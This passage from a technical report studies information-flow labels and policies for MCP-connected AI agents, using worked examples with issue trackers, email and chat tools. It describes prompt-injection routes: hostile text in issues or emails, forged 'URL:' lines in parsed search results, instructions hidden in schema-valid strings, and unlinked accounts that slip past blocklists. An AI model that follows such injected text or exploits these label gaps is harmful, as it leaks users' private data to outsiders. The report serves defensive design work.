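The missing information must therefore come from the server's author, the organisation that deploys the server, automatic inference, or a default that assumes the worst. To compare these sources, suppose Alex's company connects its agent to a third-party MCP server for an issue tracker. The server's `list_issues` tool takes a project's name and returns the text of that project's open issues. The tool has no output schema or annotations. The company keeps two projects on the tracker: `docs`, where anyone on the internet can read and file issues, and `billing`, which only certain employees can open.

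### Labels from the server's author

A tool's author knows what its code does and how the service behind it controls access. GitHub, for example, has added a feature to its own MCP server that attaches a label to the server's results. According to Microsoft, which collaborated on the feature, a client turns it on by adding the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels` to its server configuration.

The rules are in a package whose documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, lists 17 labelling functions with the reasoning behind them. Each returns two values: trusted or untrusted, and public or private. A selection shows how much they depend on details of GitHub:

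| Result | Trust | Readers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public | Outsiders can contribute text through pull requests |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private | Only collaborators can make changes |
| Issues in any repository | Untrusted | Same as the repository | An attacker may control the text |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Always private | GitHub maintains the list, and seeing it requires write access |
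| Releases | Trusted | Public only if the repository is public and no release is a draft | Collaborators publish releases; outsiders cannot see drafts |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Always private | Alerts quote suspect code and sometimes the leaked secret itself |

Nobody could derive these rules from the tools' names. The list of collaborators on a public repository looks public but isn't, and an author who forgot about draft releases would label some private text as public. The correct label for a tool also varies between calls, depending on which repository it reads and, for releases, on what it returns.

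The server gives the result of a search across several repositories a single label, which is private if any matching repository is private. According to pkg.go.dev, it does this because the client receives the result as a single block, and once the items are together in a model's context, they can be sent anywhere together. An interpreter that stores results in variables could keep the items apart, so the single label is stricter than it needs. Labeling fields separately would avoid this, but requires an output schema.

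GitHub added this coverage in stages. The documentation for a version from 18 May, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), lists only four functions, for file contents, the user's own profile, issue lists and searches. GitHub had added the other 13 by version 1.3.0. Even an organisation with experts on the service needed more than one release to cover it, and smaller developers have less reason to start.

Experts can also disagree about which content to trust. The package treats issues as untrusted even in private repositories. But GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a draft from the company's Agentic Workflows team, gives every item in a private repository the level "approved", the default minimum for showing an agent content from public repositories. Both rules are defensible, because only people with access can file an issue in a private repository, but they may paste in text from a customer's email.

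The gateway specification handles some of this by letting deployers adjust the author's rules. The gateway gives each item a level based on the writer's relationship to the repository and on whether the change has been merged. Deployers can name users whose content they always trust or always block. They can also choose issue tags that raise or lower an item's level, so a reviewer can approve an outsider's bug report by tagging it. The gateway removes items below the threshold before the agent receives the response. These rules apply only to GitHub's server.

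For `list_issues`, an author who followed GitHub's package would label issues from `docs` as untrusted and public, and issues from `billing` as untrusted and private. Private here means readable by everyone with access to the project. A client would still have to turn "private" into a list of people.

These labels are only as reliable as their author is honest and careful. A hostile author would mark the server's output as trusted, so a client should accept labels only from authors it already trusts, as with annotations. The exception is a label stricter than the one the client would have used, which it can safely accept from anyone.

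### Labels from the deployer

The company that connects a server can write the labels itself. It then doesn't have to trust the opinion of the server's author, and it knows facts that the author cannot, such as who works on billing. In Microsoft's open-source gateway, the company writes an output schema, a label function and a policy for each tool.

The deployer writes the label function in Python. For `list_issues` it might look roughly like this, with a simplified interface:

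```
def label_list_issues(args, args_label):
    if args["project"] == "billing":
        data = Label("trusted", readers=members_of("billing"))
    else:
        data = Label("untrusted", readers=EVERYONE)
    return combine(args_label, data)
```

The `combine` step keeps any restriction that came in with the arguments, because a result can reveal what someone searched for. The `else` branch is safe only while `docs` is the one other project. If the company adds a confidential project, this function will label its issues as public. A more careful version would name `docs` explicitly and give unknown projects the strictest label.

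The deployer can write the policy in Rego or choose one from a built-in set. In Microsoft's example, a custom policy controls posting a message to a Teams channel. Before the call, the policy fetches the channel's members from the Teams server and compares them with the permitted readers of the message. If every member may read the message, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the policy prompts the user, naming the people who would gain access. It skips the prompt when nothing untrusted has influenced the call, on the assumption that the user then intended to share the information. The author of such a policy has to know what each argument means and which other tool returns the channel's members. Microsoft has done this work for selected tools in its own Work IQ servers, which give agents access to mail and Teams.

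Simpler schemes need less annotation. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, asks the developer or administrator for two labels per tool, one for the confidentiality (high or low) of what the tool reads and one for that of the places it writes to. This works for a tool with one kind of data, but not for `list_issues`, which reads both a public and a private project. Ntousakis proposes either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each result, which needs the tool developer's help, or splitting it into a public tool and a private one, which relies on the planner to pick the right tool.

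Microsoft uses a similar shorthand in its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. A developer can declare, in one line each, that a tool's output is always untrusted, that a tool must not run under the influence of untrusted data, or that a tool accepts only data up to a certain confidentiality level. Tools that return mixed data can label each item instead.

The function above labels issues from `docs` untrusted and public, as the author would. It labels issues from `billing` trusted, because the company knows that only its employees can file them. This label is more permissive than the author's, and it is correct only as long as employees don't paste in outside text and no automatic process turns customers' emails into issues.

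### Labels inferred from code, configuration and runs

Ntousakis names manual annotation as the main limitation of the two-word scheme and suggests inferring the annotations from source code, deployment files and runtime behaviour. Existing tools do parts of this, but they were built to find vulnerabilities.

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a program that traces data through a server's source code without running it. It follows arguments to sensitive operations such as shell commands, and outside content or internal secrets to the tool's result. The second direction is relevant to labels because a result is untrusted if the text of a web response can reach it.

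Finding where each tool begins is a large part of analysing a server, because a scanner that misses a tool's registration never examines that tool. Hou and colleagues examined 200 servers by hand and found that developers register tools in many ways. Some use a simple declaration, while others use a general handler that picks a function by name. MCP-BiFlow recognises ten ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing calls to it. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, more than the general-purpose scanners that the researchers compared it with. Across 15,452 repositories, it flagged groups of suspicious flows in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of those servers.

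Tan and colleagues' system, SandScope, runs the tools instead. It plants recognisable strings in environment variables, files and arguments, calls the tools and looks for those strings in the results. Of the 91 projects it tried to run, only 35 built, started and answered calls. In a deeper test of 33 of these, planted strings came back in 12. Some cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated a repository's name. But in one case, a tool returned a string planted in an environment variable, which in a real deployment might have held an access key.

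SandScope avoids tools whose names suggest that they write, delete or send things, so it gathers little evidence about the calls that most need a policy. It can also miss data that a tool has summarised or encrypted. Tan and colleagues say that finding no flow in a test doesn't prove there is none.

That limits how much inference can improve on a cautious default. An observed flow from the web to a tool's result justifies an untrusted label, but a cautious client would already have used that label. Inference would help if it showed that a tool reads nothing from outside, because the client could then relax the label, but the evidence for this is the weakest. MCP-BiFlow missed two of 32 known cases, and a client that treated "no flow found" as "trusted" would mislabel the tools in such cases. Scans are better suited to checking labels that an author or deployer has already written, because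 one observed flow can prove a permissive label wrong.

Configuration can give firmer evidence, because the deployer controls it. If a server runs in a container with no network access, mounted files or credentials, its results can depend only on its arguments, its own code and any state it keeps from earlier calls. The results of a unit converter in such a container can simply carry its arguments' labels, if the deployer trusts the code and the tool keeps no state. Ntousakis suggests using a tool's declared needs to set these restrictions, so that a tool declared not to use the network cannot use it. Deployers can't restrict a remote server this way.

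Microsoft describes a form of inference that takes less work and relies on annotations and authentication. The client assumes that every argument may flow into the result, marks the output of open-world tools as untrusted, and marks the output of tools that require a login as private. It can derive policies in the same way, such as always allowing read-only tools that stay within a closed domain, sending only public data to read-only tools that contact the outside world, and always requiring approval for destructive tools. Under these rules and MCP's default values, a person would have to approve every call to the 1,626 unannotated tools in Afsar's sample.

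A scan of the code would show that text from the tracker's web service reaches the result of `list_issues`, so inference would label the result untrusted. It would also label the result private, because the configuration contains Alex's access token. Neither the code nor the configuration shows that `docs` is public or who belongs to `billing`, so Alex, whose token fetched the data, is the only reader the client can be sure of.

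### Assuming the worst

When nobody has labelled a tool, the client still has to label its results. The strictest usable label marks them as untrusted and readable only by the user. The client can apply this label without knowing anything about the tool, and if the label is wrong, it blocks legitimate work but doesn't allow an attack.

Microsoft's defaults show that designers don't always choose the strictest option. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) says that the Agent Framework treated a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it, and asks users whether a stricter default would be worthwhile. The framework's current documentation says that unlabelled tools default to untrusted and public.

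The newer default treats data from an unlabeled tool as untrusted but public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the framework will still stop those records from influencing a tool that refuses untrusted data. But a rule that keeps private data out of public comments will not stop an agent from posting the records, because they are labeled "public". Microsoft's documentation describes the default as failing closed, which is true only for trust. A developer can change the default confidentiality label with the `default_confidentiality` setting.

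A worst-case rule for results needs a matching rule for calls. An unlabelled tool might forward its arguments to anyone, so a cautious client would send it only public data or ask the user first. This caution can block an ordinary search for a customer's name in an unlabelled address book.

For `list_issues`, the worst-case label is the same on every call. Here are the labels from all four sources, where "members" means people with access to the project:

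| Source of the label | Issues from `docs` | Issues from `billing` |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, members |
| Deployer | Untrusted, public | Trusted, members |
| Inference | Untrusted, Alex only | Untrusted, Alex only |
| Worst case | Untrusted, Alex only | Untrusted, Alex only |

Suppose Alex asks for four things. The policy for posting a message requires that everyone who can see the destination be allowed to read the text. The policy for assigning an issue requires trusted arguments. Alex names the destinations in the request.

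| Task | Author | Deployer | Inference | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show Alex a summary of the `billing` issues | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post a summary of the `docs` issues on the public forum | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Post a summary of the `billing` issues in a channel where everyone is a member of the project | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
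| Assign each `billing` issue to the employee named in its text | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Inference was no better than assuming the worst case here, because the tool does return outside text and use a private login. It would have helped with the unit converter. If an agent converted a price from a contract and tried to send it to a colleague who is allowed to read the contract, the send would fail under the worst-case label because only Alex could read the converted figure.

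All four labels allow the first task, in which the result goes only to the user. An agent that mostly reads and summarises therefore loses little by running on worst-case labels. The blocks affect agents that pass results from one service to another, and passing results this way is the main reason to connect several servers.

### The work for 300 tools

Suppose a company connects 300 tools and wants full labels for all of them through a gateway like Microsoft's. At 14 tools per server, the average in Afsar's sample, it would connect about 21 servers. The estimate below assumes that no server author supplies labels and that output schemas are as rare as in Shi and colleagues' sample, which would leave 262 tools without one. It also assumes that three quarters of the tools can use a built-in policy and the rest need their own. The times per item are guesses and exclude testing and review.

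| Work | Items | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output schemas | 262 | 15 minutes | 66 hours |
| Label functions, including finding out who can write and read the data | 300 | 30 minutes | 150 hours |
| Choosing a built-in policy | 225 | 5 minutes | 19 hours |
| Writing a custom policy | 75 | 2 hours | 150 hours |
| Total | | | 385 hours |

That is almost ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The total depends heavily on how many tools need custom policies, and would rise to about 530 hours if half of them did. Few tools seem to be trivial. Tan and colleagues recovered descriptions or registrations for 1,127 tools and classed 79% as having at least one security-sensitive capability, such as access to the network, files or a database.

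Sharing label functions between tools would reduce the work. GitHub uses one function for issue and repository searches, and another for branches, tags and several other kinds of repository data. If each label function served four tools, and matching a tool to its function took five minutes, the total would fall to just under 300 hours. Having authors write labels once for every customer to reuse would save much more, because otherwise each company has to research how the same service controls access.

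A company can also start with worst-case labels everywhere and improve them where they cause problems. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a setting that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can see which calls a policy would have stopped. They can then label the tools that cause the most false alarms. If 60 of the 300 tools caused nearly all of them, and those tools were otherwise typical, the first round of labelling would take about two weeks. The trial has to start from strict defaults for both readers and trust, or developers won't see which tasks the secrecy rules would block. Because the agent is unprotected during the trial, it should be run in a test environment.

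The company then has to keep the labels up to date. Afsar cites a study by Bharti of 19,099 registry servers, 8.6% of which rewrote their descriptions over 89 days. At that rate, about two of the company's 21 servers would change their descriptions each quarter. More may need another review, because a server's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. The company can control when a local package changes by fixing its version, but the operator of a remote server can change the code at any time. A server can also add tools after the company has approved it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) observes that a typical client exposes every tool a server lists, including later additions. If the client gave each new tool the worst-case label until someone reviewed it, the tool would at least not inherit permissions that the company meant for something else.

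## What does an output schema make possible?

An output schema names the fields of a tool's result before anyone calls the tool. An interpreter can then label each field separately instead of having to put one label on the whole result. The planner also needs the field names because, in a CaMeL-style system, it writes its program without seeing any results. To write `emails[0].date`, for example, it needs to be told that the tool returns a list of items with a `date`. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), which has small models call MCP tools from programs, lists misusing a tool's output as one of three kinds of mistake that models make with unfamiliar servers.

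### What the specification requires

MCP added structured results in its revision of 18 June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The November revision made the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema the default for tool schemas (Model Context Protocol, 2025). JSON Schema is a standard language for describing the shape of JSON data.

In a tool result, the `content` field holds blocks of text, images and other media, and `structuredContent` holds JSON. If the tool has an output schema, the server must fill in `structuredContent` and should repeat the JSON as text in `content` for older clients. Model Context Protocol also allows structured content without a schema. An interpreter could then label the JSON fields once they arrived, but their names wouldn't be available to the planner in advance.

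At first, structured content had to be a JSON object, so a tool could not return a plain list. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose developer had to wrap a list of hourly forecasts in an object that was otherwise unnecessary. FastMCP, a popular Python library for writing servers, added the wrapper automatically, and clients needed matching code to remove it. These workarounds caused bugs, including one in which a certain kind of schema broke every tool on a server.

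The current revision drops the restriction, so a server can return a list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an output schema can also use any JSON Schema keyword, including `anyOf` for results with several possible shapes. Older clients may reject a list, so a server that returns one must include the text copy.

The new freedom also allows schemas that are useless for labelling. The empty schema `{}` is valid and matches everything, and `{"type": "string"}` is a correct schema for a tool that returns one long text. A schema can also be used to attack the client. The keyword `$ref` can point to a web address, so a client that fetched it automatically would send requests wherever the schema's author chose. The specification forbids automatic fetching, and McBride and Hungerford recommend limiting schema depth and validation time.

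### Three emails, with and without a schema

Suppose Alex tells an agent: "Send marco@example.com the newest message about the launch, and remind me about it a week after it arrived." The mail server's `search_emails` tool returns matches with the newest first, and it has this schema:

```
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sender":  { "type": "string" },
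      "date":    { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body":    { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["sender", "date", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The search finds three emails. Priya sent the newest one to Alex and copied Marco. Dana sent Alex a budget, and a print shop outside the company sent Alex a quote.

Alex's company has written a label function for the tool that lets the people on each email read all of that email's fields. The four fields don't include the other recipients, so the function looks them up with a second call to the mail server. It marks subjects and bodies as untrusted because the senders wrote them. It also marks the senders' addresses as untrusted, even when the mail system has verified them, because an attacker can write from a genuine address of their own. It marks only the date as trusted, because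 the company's mail system records when each message arrives.

| Email | `date` | `sender`, `subject`, `body` | Readers of all four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| `emails[0]`, from Priya | Trusted | Untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco |
| `emails[1]`, from Dana | Trusted | Untrusted | Alex, Dana |
| `emails[2]`, from the print shop | Trusted | Untrusted | Alex, the print shop |

The planner writes this program:

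```
emails = search_emails("launch")
newest = emails[0]
send_email(recipients=["marco@example.com"], subject="Launch", body=newest.body)
create_reminder(date=newest.date + days(7), title="Launch")
```

The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted address and permission for every recipient to read the body. Marco's address comes from Alex's request and Marco may read Priya's email, so the interpreter sends the message. The policy for `create_reminder` requires a trusted date, so that outsiders can't fill Alex's calendar. The date of Priya's email is trusted, and adding seven days leaves it trusted, so this call also succeeds.

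Now suppose the server returns the same three emails as one block of text. The interpreter has a single value to label. That value is untrusted, and its readers are {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Dana} ∩ {Alex, print shop} = {Alex}. The program has to ask the quarantined model for the parts it needs:

```
text = search_emails("launch")
body = query_ai_assistant("Copy the body of the first email: " + text, str)
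date = query_ai_assistant("When did the first email arrive? " + text, datetime)
```

Both answers inherit the label of the whole text. Marco is not a permitted reader of `body`, and `date` is untrusted, so neither call satisfies its policy.

The interpreter has good reason to refuse, because the quarantined model read all three emails and the text it returned as Priya's message could include figures from Dana's budget. The print shop could also have included text in its quote that looked like a newer email with a different date.

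The version with fields works partly because the program picks the email by its position. If the planner had written a loop to find Priya's email, the program would have checked all three `sender` fields. A strict interpreter would then apply the labels of all three to whatever the program did with the match, and Alex would again be the only permitted reader. Even the position reveals a little, because it depends on all three dates. If Marco knows what Alex asked for, he learns that no later message about the launch has arrived. The example treats the list's order as harmless, but a deployer would have to decide whether that is true for each tool.

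### How labels attach to fields by path

Microsoft sends labels in the `_meta` field of calls and results. Each label has a key in JSONPath, a standard notation for positions in a JSON document, where `$` is the whole document. For the email search, the labels could begin like this:

```
"com.github.ifc/labels": {
  "$.structuredContent[0]": {
    "integrity": "untrusted",
    "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya", "marco"] },
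  "$.structuredContent[0].date": {
    "integrity": "trusted",
    "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya", "marco"] },
  "$.structuredContent[1]": {
    "integrity": "untrusted",
    "confidentiality": ["alex", "dana"] },
  ...
```

The label function doesn't need to list every field. An item's label also applies to everything nested inside it, so the body of Priya's email takes the label of `$.structuredContent[0]`, while the date has its own. A container with no label gets the combined labels of its contents, so the whole list is untrusted and readable only by Alex, as the block of text was.

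A container with an explicit label keeps that label even if something inside it is more restricted. In Microsoft's example of a message to a Teams channel, the whole call (`$`) is labeled untrusted and public, but the message text is trusted and only two people may read it. The call's label describes the context in which the model wrote the call, and Microsoft's policy uses it only for that. A policy that used the label on `$` to determine the message's confidentiality would treat restricted text as public, so whoever writes the policy has to look up the label on the specific argument.

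The text copy in `content` contains all three emails, so it should carry their combined label. An interpreter that has valid structured content can discard the text. Some servers put extra information in the text, however. Apify's server, for example, adds a short summary of the results, and a client that keeps the summary should label it as strictly as the whole text.

Paths can stop matching when a server changes. A server that used to wrap its list might start returning the list directly, as the current revision allows. The date would then move from `$.structuredContent.result[0].date` to `$.structuredContent[0].date`, and the old path would match nothing. If the label function had put a strict label on `$` and relaxed it for named fields, the date would get the strict label and some tasks would fail. If the function had instead started from a public label and restricted named fields,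 private emails would become public without any error.

With separate labels, an agent could also show its planner part of a result. Microsoft suggests revealing the structure and the harmless fields while keeping the rest in variables that only the quarantined model can read. Alex's planner could see that there were three emails and when they arrived, but not their text. Outsiders would still have some influence over the planner, since anyone can add an email to the list.

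### Policies that check each argument

Field labels are useful only if the next tool's policy has different rules for different arguments. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a webpage and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that judges the call by its least trusted argument must either block this legitimate task or also allow emails whose recipient is determined by the page.

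PACT gives each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. A recipient or web address is a target and must come from a trusted source, while message text is content and can come from an outside source. In tests built around mixed trust, PACT completed all the tasks and stopped all the attacks when the researchers supplied the correct source of every value.

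PACT did less well when it had to work out roles and sources for itself. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models but completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, which was still 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Fan and colleagues attribute the advantage to checking arguments separately, and they class CaMeL with the systems that judge whole calls. That classification is debatable because a CaMeL policy receives a label for every argument, and Dromedary's rule about recipients depends on one such label. PACT also lets the agent replan after seeing results, which could explain some of the difference.

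The experiment is better evidence that a value's source is hard to recover afterwards. PACT compares each argument with earlier results, applies some rules of thumb and uses a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time. An interpreter that reads `newest.date` from a structured result records the source as it runs, so the source doesn't have to be inferred later.

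### Recovering structure from text

Few tools declare output schemas, so an interpreter often has to find the fields itself. *Structured Content vs Content*, a 2026 survey of the code of 22 popular open-source servers, found that three returned structured content, nine returned JSON as text, and the other ten mostly turned their data into prose, Markdown or YAML. The survey picked servers that handle results in different ways, so these proportions may not hold for servers in general.

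The structure of a tool's output is sometimes lost only at the last step. Supabase's developers declare an output schema for every database tool, but a shared library removes the schemas before clients see them, and clients are instructed to parse the JSON in the text. *DADL* cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers in which 92% of the tools were bare wrappers around web APIs. A deployer could call such an API directly and get its original response.

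A deployer can also write a parser. Parsing JSON in a text block takes one line of code plus a schema that the deployer writes after studying the output. A parser does the same thing every time, so each field can have its own source and label, as if the server had sent structured content. DADL does this compactly for web APIs, using one expression to select the useful part of a response and then a filter to rename or drop fields.

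Parsing prose is riskier than parsing JSON. Tavily's search server returns its results as text with the headings `Title:`, `URL:` and `Content:`. If it copies line breaks from webpages unchanged, the owner of a page could include a line that starts with `URL:`. A simple parser would mistake that line for the real address and give the attacker's text whatever label the deployer had chosen for addresses. JSON prevents this by escaping quotation marks and line breaks inside strings. A parser should assign different trust levels to fields only when the format prevents the author of one field from forging another.

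When the output format changes, a parser that looks up fields by name will usually stop with an error, but one that relies on position may keep running. The survey's example of flattened data is a line with a company's name, type, revenue and number of staff, separated by dashes. If the server added a country after the name, a parser that counted dashes would put every later value in the wrong field.

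Software can also infer a schema by making test calls and deriving one that fits all the results. Someone then labels the fields, and the labels can be as precise as with a declared schema. But the inferred schema reflects only what those calls returned. If none of the test emails had an attachment, the schema will have no field for one. If employees wrote every issue in the sample, nothing in it will show that outsiders can file issues too. If the tool's output later changes, a schema that forbids unknown fields will reject legitimate results, while one that allows them will let in fields that nobody has labelled.

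*ETOM* (2025), a benchmark for agents that combine MCP tools, uses a language model to infer a plausible output schema from the tool's name, description and input schema, without samples. The inferred schema is good enough for inventing test tasks, but an interpreter would need to check it against real results before relying on it.

The quarantined model can extract values from any text, however irregular. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent planner that tracks labels and extracts values this way. Constrained decoding limits the model's output at each step to what a schema permits, so the answer always has the right type.

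Extraction restores the fields but not their separate labels. Under Girrens and Wang's rules for SPA, an extracted date has the correct type but remains untrusted, as in Alex's second program.

FIDES recovers some of the lost flexibility by including the type in the label, so that a policy can relax the label for narrow types. Narrow types limit what an attacker can do with a value they control, since a yes-or-no answer lets them choose only between two outcomes, while a string lets them write anything. Alex's company might accept an extracted date for a reminder, because a false date does little harm. Types would not help with the message to Marco, because its body is free text. With its policies on, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, though both models are now old. Costa and colleagues credit the gain to hiding data in variables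 as well as to typed extraction.

A quarantined model can usually handle a new layout without code changes, but this can hide a failure. If the mail server stopped including arrival dates, the model might return a date mentioned in the body of the email, and the type check would accept it. Each extraction also requires a model call. An interpreter can combine the methods by trying a parser first and using the quarantined model only if the parser fails. When it falls back to the model, the labels automatically become stricter, because the extracted values inherit the label of the whole text.

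### What a valid result can still contain

A hostile instruction can pass a schema check because it is a valid string. If Priya had pasted text from a malicious webpage into her email, the interpreter would have forwarded the text to Marco, whose own agent might later read it. Fan and colleagues state that PACT's guarantee does not cover harmful text inside an argument that is allowed to carry outside content.

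Narrower types leave less room for an attack, because a number or a choice from a fixed list can't hold an instruction. But JSON Schema 2020-12 treats the `format` keyword as only an annotation by default. Unless a developer turns on format checking, a validator may accept any string in the `date` field of Alex's search, including a paragraph of instructions.

A schema also doesn't identify who wrote a field's contents. A tool that returns posts from a public forum and one that returns a company's internal announcements can have identical schemas, but their results need different labels. A single field can also contain text by several authors. Emails often quote earlier messages, and if the schema has only one `body` field, the interpreter can't label the quotation separately.

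Servers do not always follow their own schemas. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 confirmed faults from MCP server projects and identifies schema enforcement as a recurring problem area. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studies 407 issues and advises developers to validate responses. MCP's tools page only recommends that clients do this, although McBride and Hungerford's proposal requires it. Validation is essential for an interpreter that relies on field labels.

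JSON Schema permits undeclared fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false, so the mail server could add a `note` field to each email and the result would still pass validation. The interpreter should remove any undeclared field or give it the strict label of the whole result.

If validation fails, the interpreter can reject the result or treat it as a single block with the combined label. It should withhold the validator's message from the planner, like any other error text. A result that passes may still be false, because the server can return any well-formed date. When Alex's company labels `date` as trusted, it relies on the mail system to record the date and on the MCP server to report it accurately.

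## How can reader sets work when each service identifies people differently?

In the example of Alex's unanswered mail, a reply that draws on Priya's sales figures and Marco's question has the reader set {Alex}, because Alex is the only person on both messages. To work that out, the interpreter has to match the Alex on Priya's message to the Alex on Marco's. This is easy with Microsoft's services because one directory gives every employee an ID. The Teams chat server uses the same IDs, so a policy can compare the readers of an email with the members of a chat channel.

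Third-party MCP servers have no common directory. If Alex's company gets its chat service and code host from other suppliers, each person might have four names:

| Service | Alex | Priya | Marco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | alex@example.com | priya@example.com | marco@example.com |
| Chat | U301 | U302 | U303 |
| Code host | alexm | pri-dev | marco-r |
| Company directory | 7001 | 7002 | 7003 |

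### Two ways to get a match wrong

An interpreter that compares these names as plain text will block harmless messages. Suppose Alex asks the agent to post a summary of Priya's message in a chat channel whose only members are Alex and Priya. The summary's readers are {alex@example.com, priya@example.com} and the channel's members are {U301, U302}. Neither member ID appears in the reader set, so the policy blocks the post.

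Combining data from two services makes this worse. If an answer draws on Priya's email and on a private issue that Alex and Priya can both open, its reader set is {alex@example.com, priya@example.com} ∩ {alexm, pri-dev}, which is empty, so even Alex isn't allowed to see the answer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant that avoids locking out its owner by putting the owner in every reader set, but the owner's contacts still need to be matched across services.

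The opposite mistake, treating two people as one, causes leaks. A company might match accounts by username, but anyone can register `marco` on a public code host, including an attacker posing as an employee. A company can also reassign an email address. If Marco leaves and a new employee gets marco@example.com, an old label that lists the address now includes the new employee.

Shared mailboxes cause the same mistake even when nobody leaves. Suppose Marco set up sales@example.com and the company's records list it as one of his addresses. The interpreter will let the agent send a message meant for Marco to that address, where four colleagues also read it.

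When the interpreter can't tell whether two names belong to the same person, it should keep them separate. This rule works for lists of permitted readers but fails for lists of blocked ones. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that always allows writes to trusted principals, always blocks writes to untrusted ones and checks the content of writes to unknown ones. If a blocked person has a second account that the system hasn't linked to the first, the system treats that account as unknown and only checks the content of writes to it.

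### Who may call a tool and who may read its result

MCP has rules about identity, but they govern who may call a server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases them on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf. Alex logs in to an authorization server, which gives the client an access token. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks it. These rules are optional and apply to servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output gets its credentials from its environment instead.

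A token can have scopes, such as `files:read`, that limit what the client may do. With that scope, Alex's agent might open one file that only Alex and Priya can see and another that the whole company can see. Both calls use the same permission, but the results have different readers, and the authorization rules have no field for those readers. In these rules, "audience" means the server that a token is for, not the readers of a result.

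Tokens don't connect a person's accounts either. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject any token not issued for it, and it must not pass the client's token to another service. To call another service, the MCP server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. These rules stop a token for one service from being used to access another. They also mean the client may not know which account the server used to fetch the data.

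That account might be a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and all of the server's users might share it. A search tool could then return files that Alex isn't allowed to open. So Alex's permission to call the tool wouldn't show that Alex, or anyone else, may read the result.

### Microsoft's channel policy

In simplified form, Microsoft's policy for posting a message to a Teams channel looks like this:

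```
if context_is_trusted:
    allow()
else:
    members = ListChannelMembers(team, channel)
    missing = members - readers_of(message)
    if missing is empty:
        allow()
    else:
        ask_user(missing)
```

Suppose the agent has drafted a message from Priya's sales figures and is about to post it in a channel with Alex, Priya and Marco. The agent has read mail from other people, so its context is untrusted. The policy fetches the three members' IDs, removes those of the two people who may read the message, and is left with Marco's. It then prompts Alex to decide whether to share the figures with Marco.

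Microsoft lets policies call only tools that are read-only and don't contact the outside world, so that a check doesn't change anything. The question to the user lists directory IDs. The client should turn these into names, because few people could tell from an ID like `a7f652fc` whether that user should see the sales figures.

The subtraction works only if the member list is complete. If a server returned an empty list after a failed lookup, the policy would find nobody missing and allow the message. If it returned only the first page of a long list, Marco could be on the second page and go unchecked. Anyone adapting the policy to another chat service should make it refuse the message when the list is empty or incomplete. They should also translate the member IDs, because otherwise the policy would find everyone missing and ask the user every time.

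The policy also leaves out some recipients. The chat server receives the text, so its operator can read it too. The company has presumably accepted that for its own Teams service, but a third-party server's operator is an additional reader. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that checks where agents send data. It requires a call to declare every actual recipient, and approving only the main one is not enough. The recipients would include everyone copied on an email and any integration that forwards a channel's messages to another system.

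### Groups, links, guests, service accounts and the public

A policy compares the people who may read a text with the people who will receive it. If it is unsure who a name refers to, it can safely leave that name out of the permitted readers, but it must keep it among the recipients. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies this to conversations. The assistant identifies the current participants from the channel's metadata. If the metadata is missing or inconsistent, the assistant behaves as if the whole public were present and uses only public facts. It also refuses to store a fact if it can't determine who was present when someone shared it.

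The table shows when to look up each of the harder kinds of principal, and what a late change does.

| Principal | When to look it up | If it changes between check and send |
|---|---|---|
| Group or channel | Before every send | A new member may be able to read the message |
| Document open to anyone with the link | When reading it, and again before writing to it | If the owner has just turned link sharing on, anyone with the link can read the new text |
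| Outside guest | Before every send, including whether the account is still active | An email may still reach a guest whose access has ended |
| Service account | When an administrator connects it, and after any change to its settings | The data goes wherever the new settings forward it |
| The public | When reading the data, to confirm that it is public | No effect, because the policy already assumed that anyone could read the text |

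**Groups and channels.** A label can name a group or list the people who were in it when the data was written. The better choice depends on whether newcomers can see old messages. In a channel with open history, someone who joins today can read last month's posts, so the label can name the channel and the policy can look up its current members. On a mailing list without an archive, newcomers never receive the old mail, so the label has to list the original recipients. Liu always lists the people who were present, which is safe in both cases but blocks some harmless sharing with newcomers.

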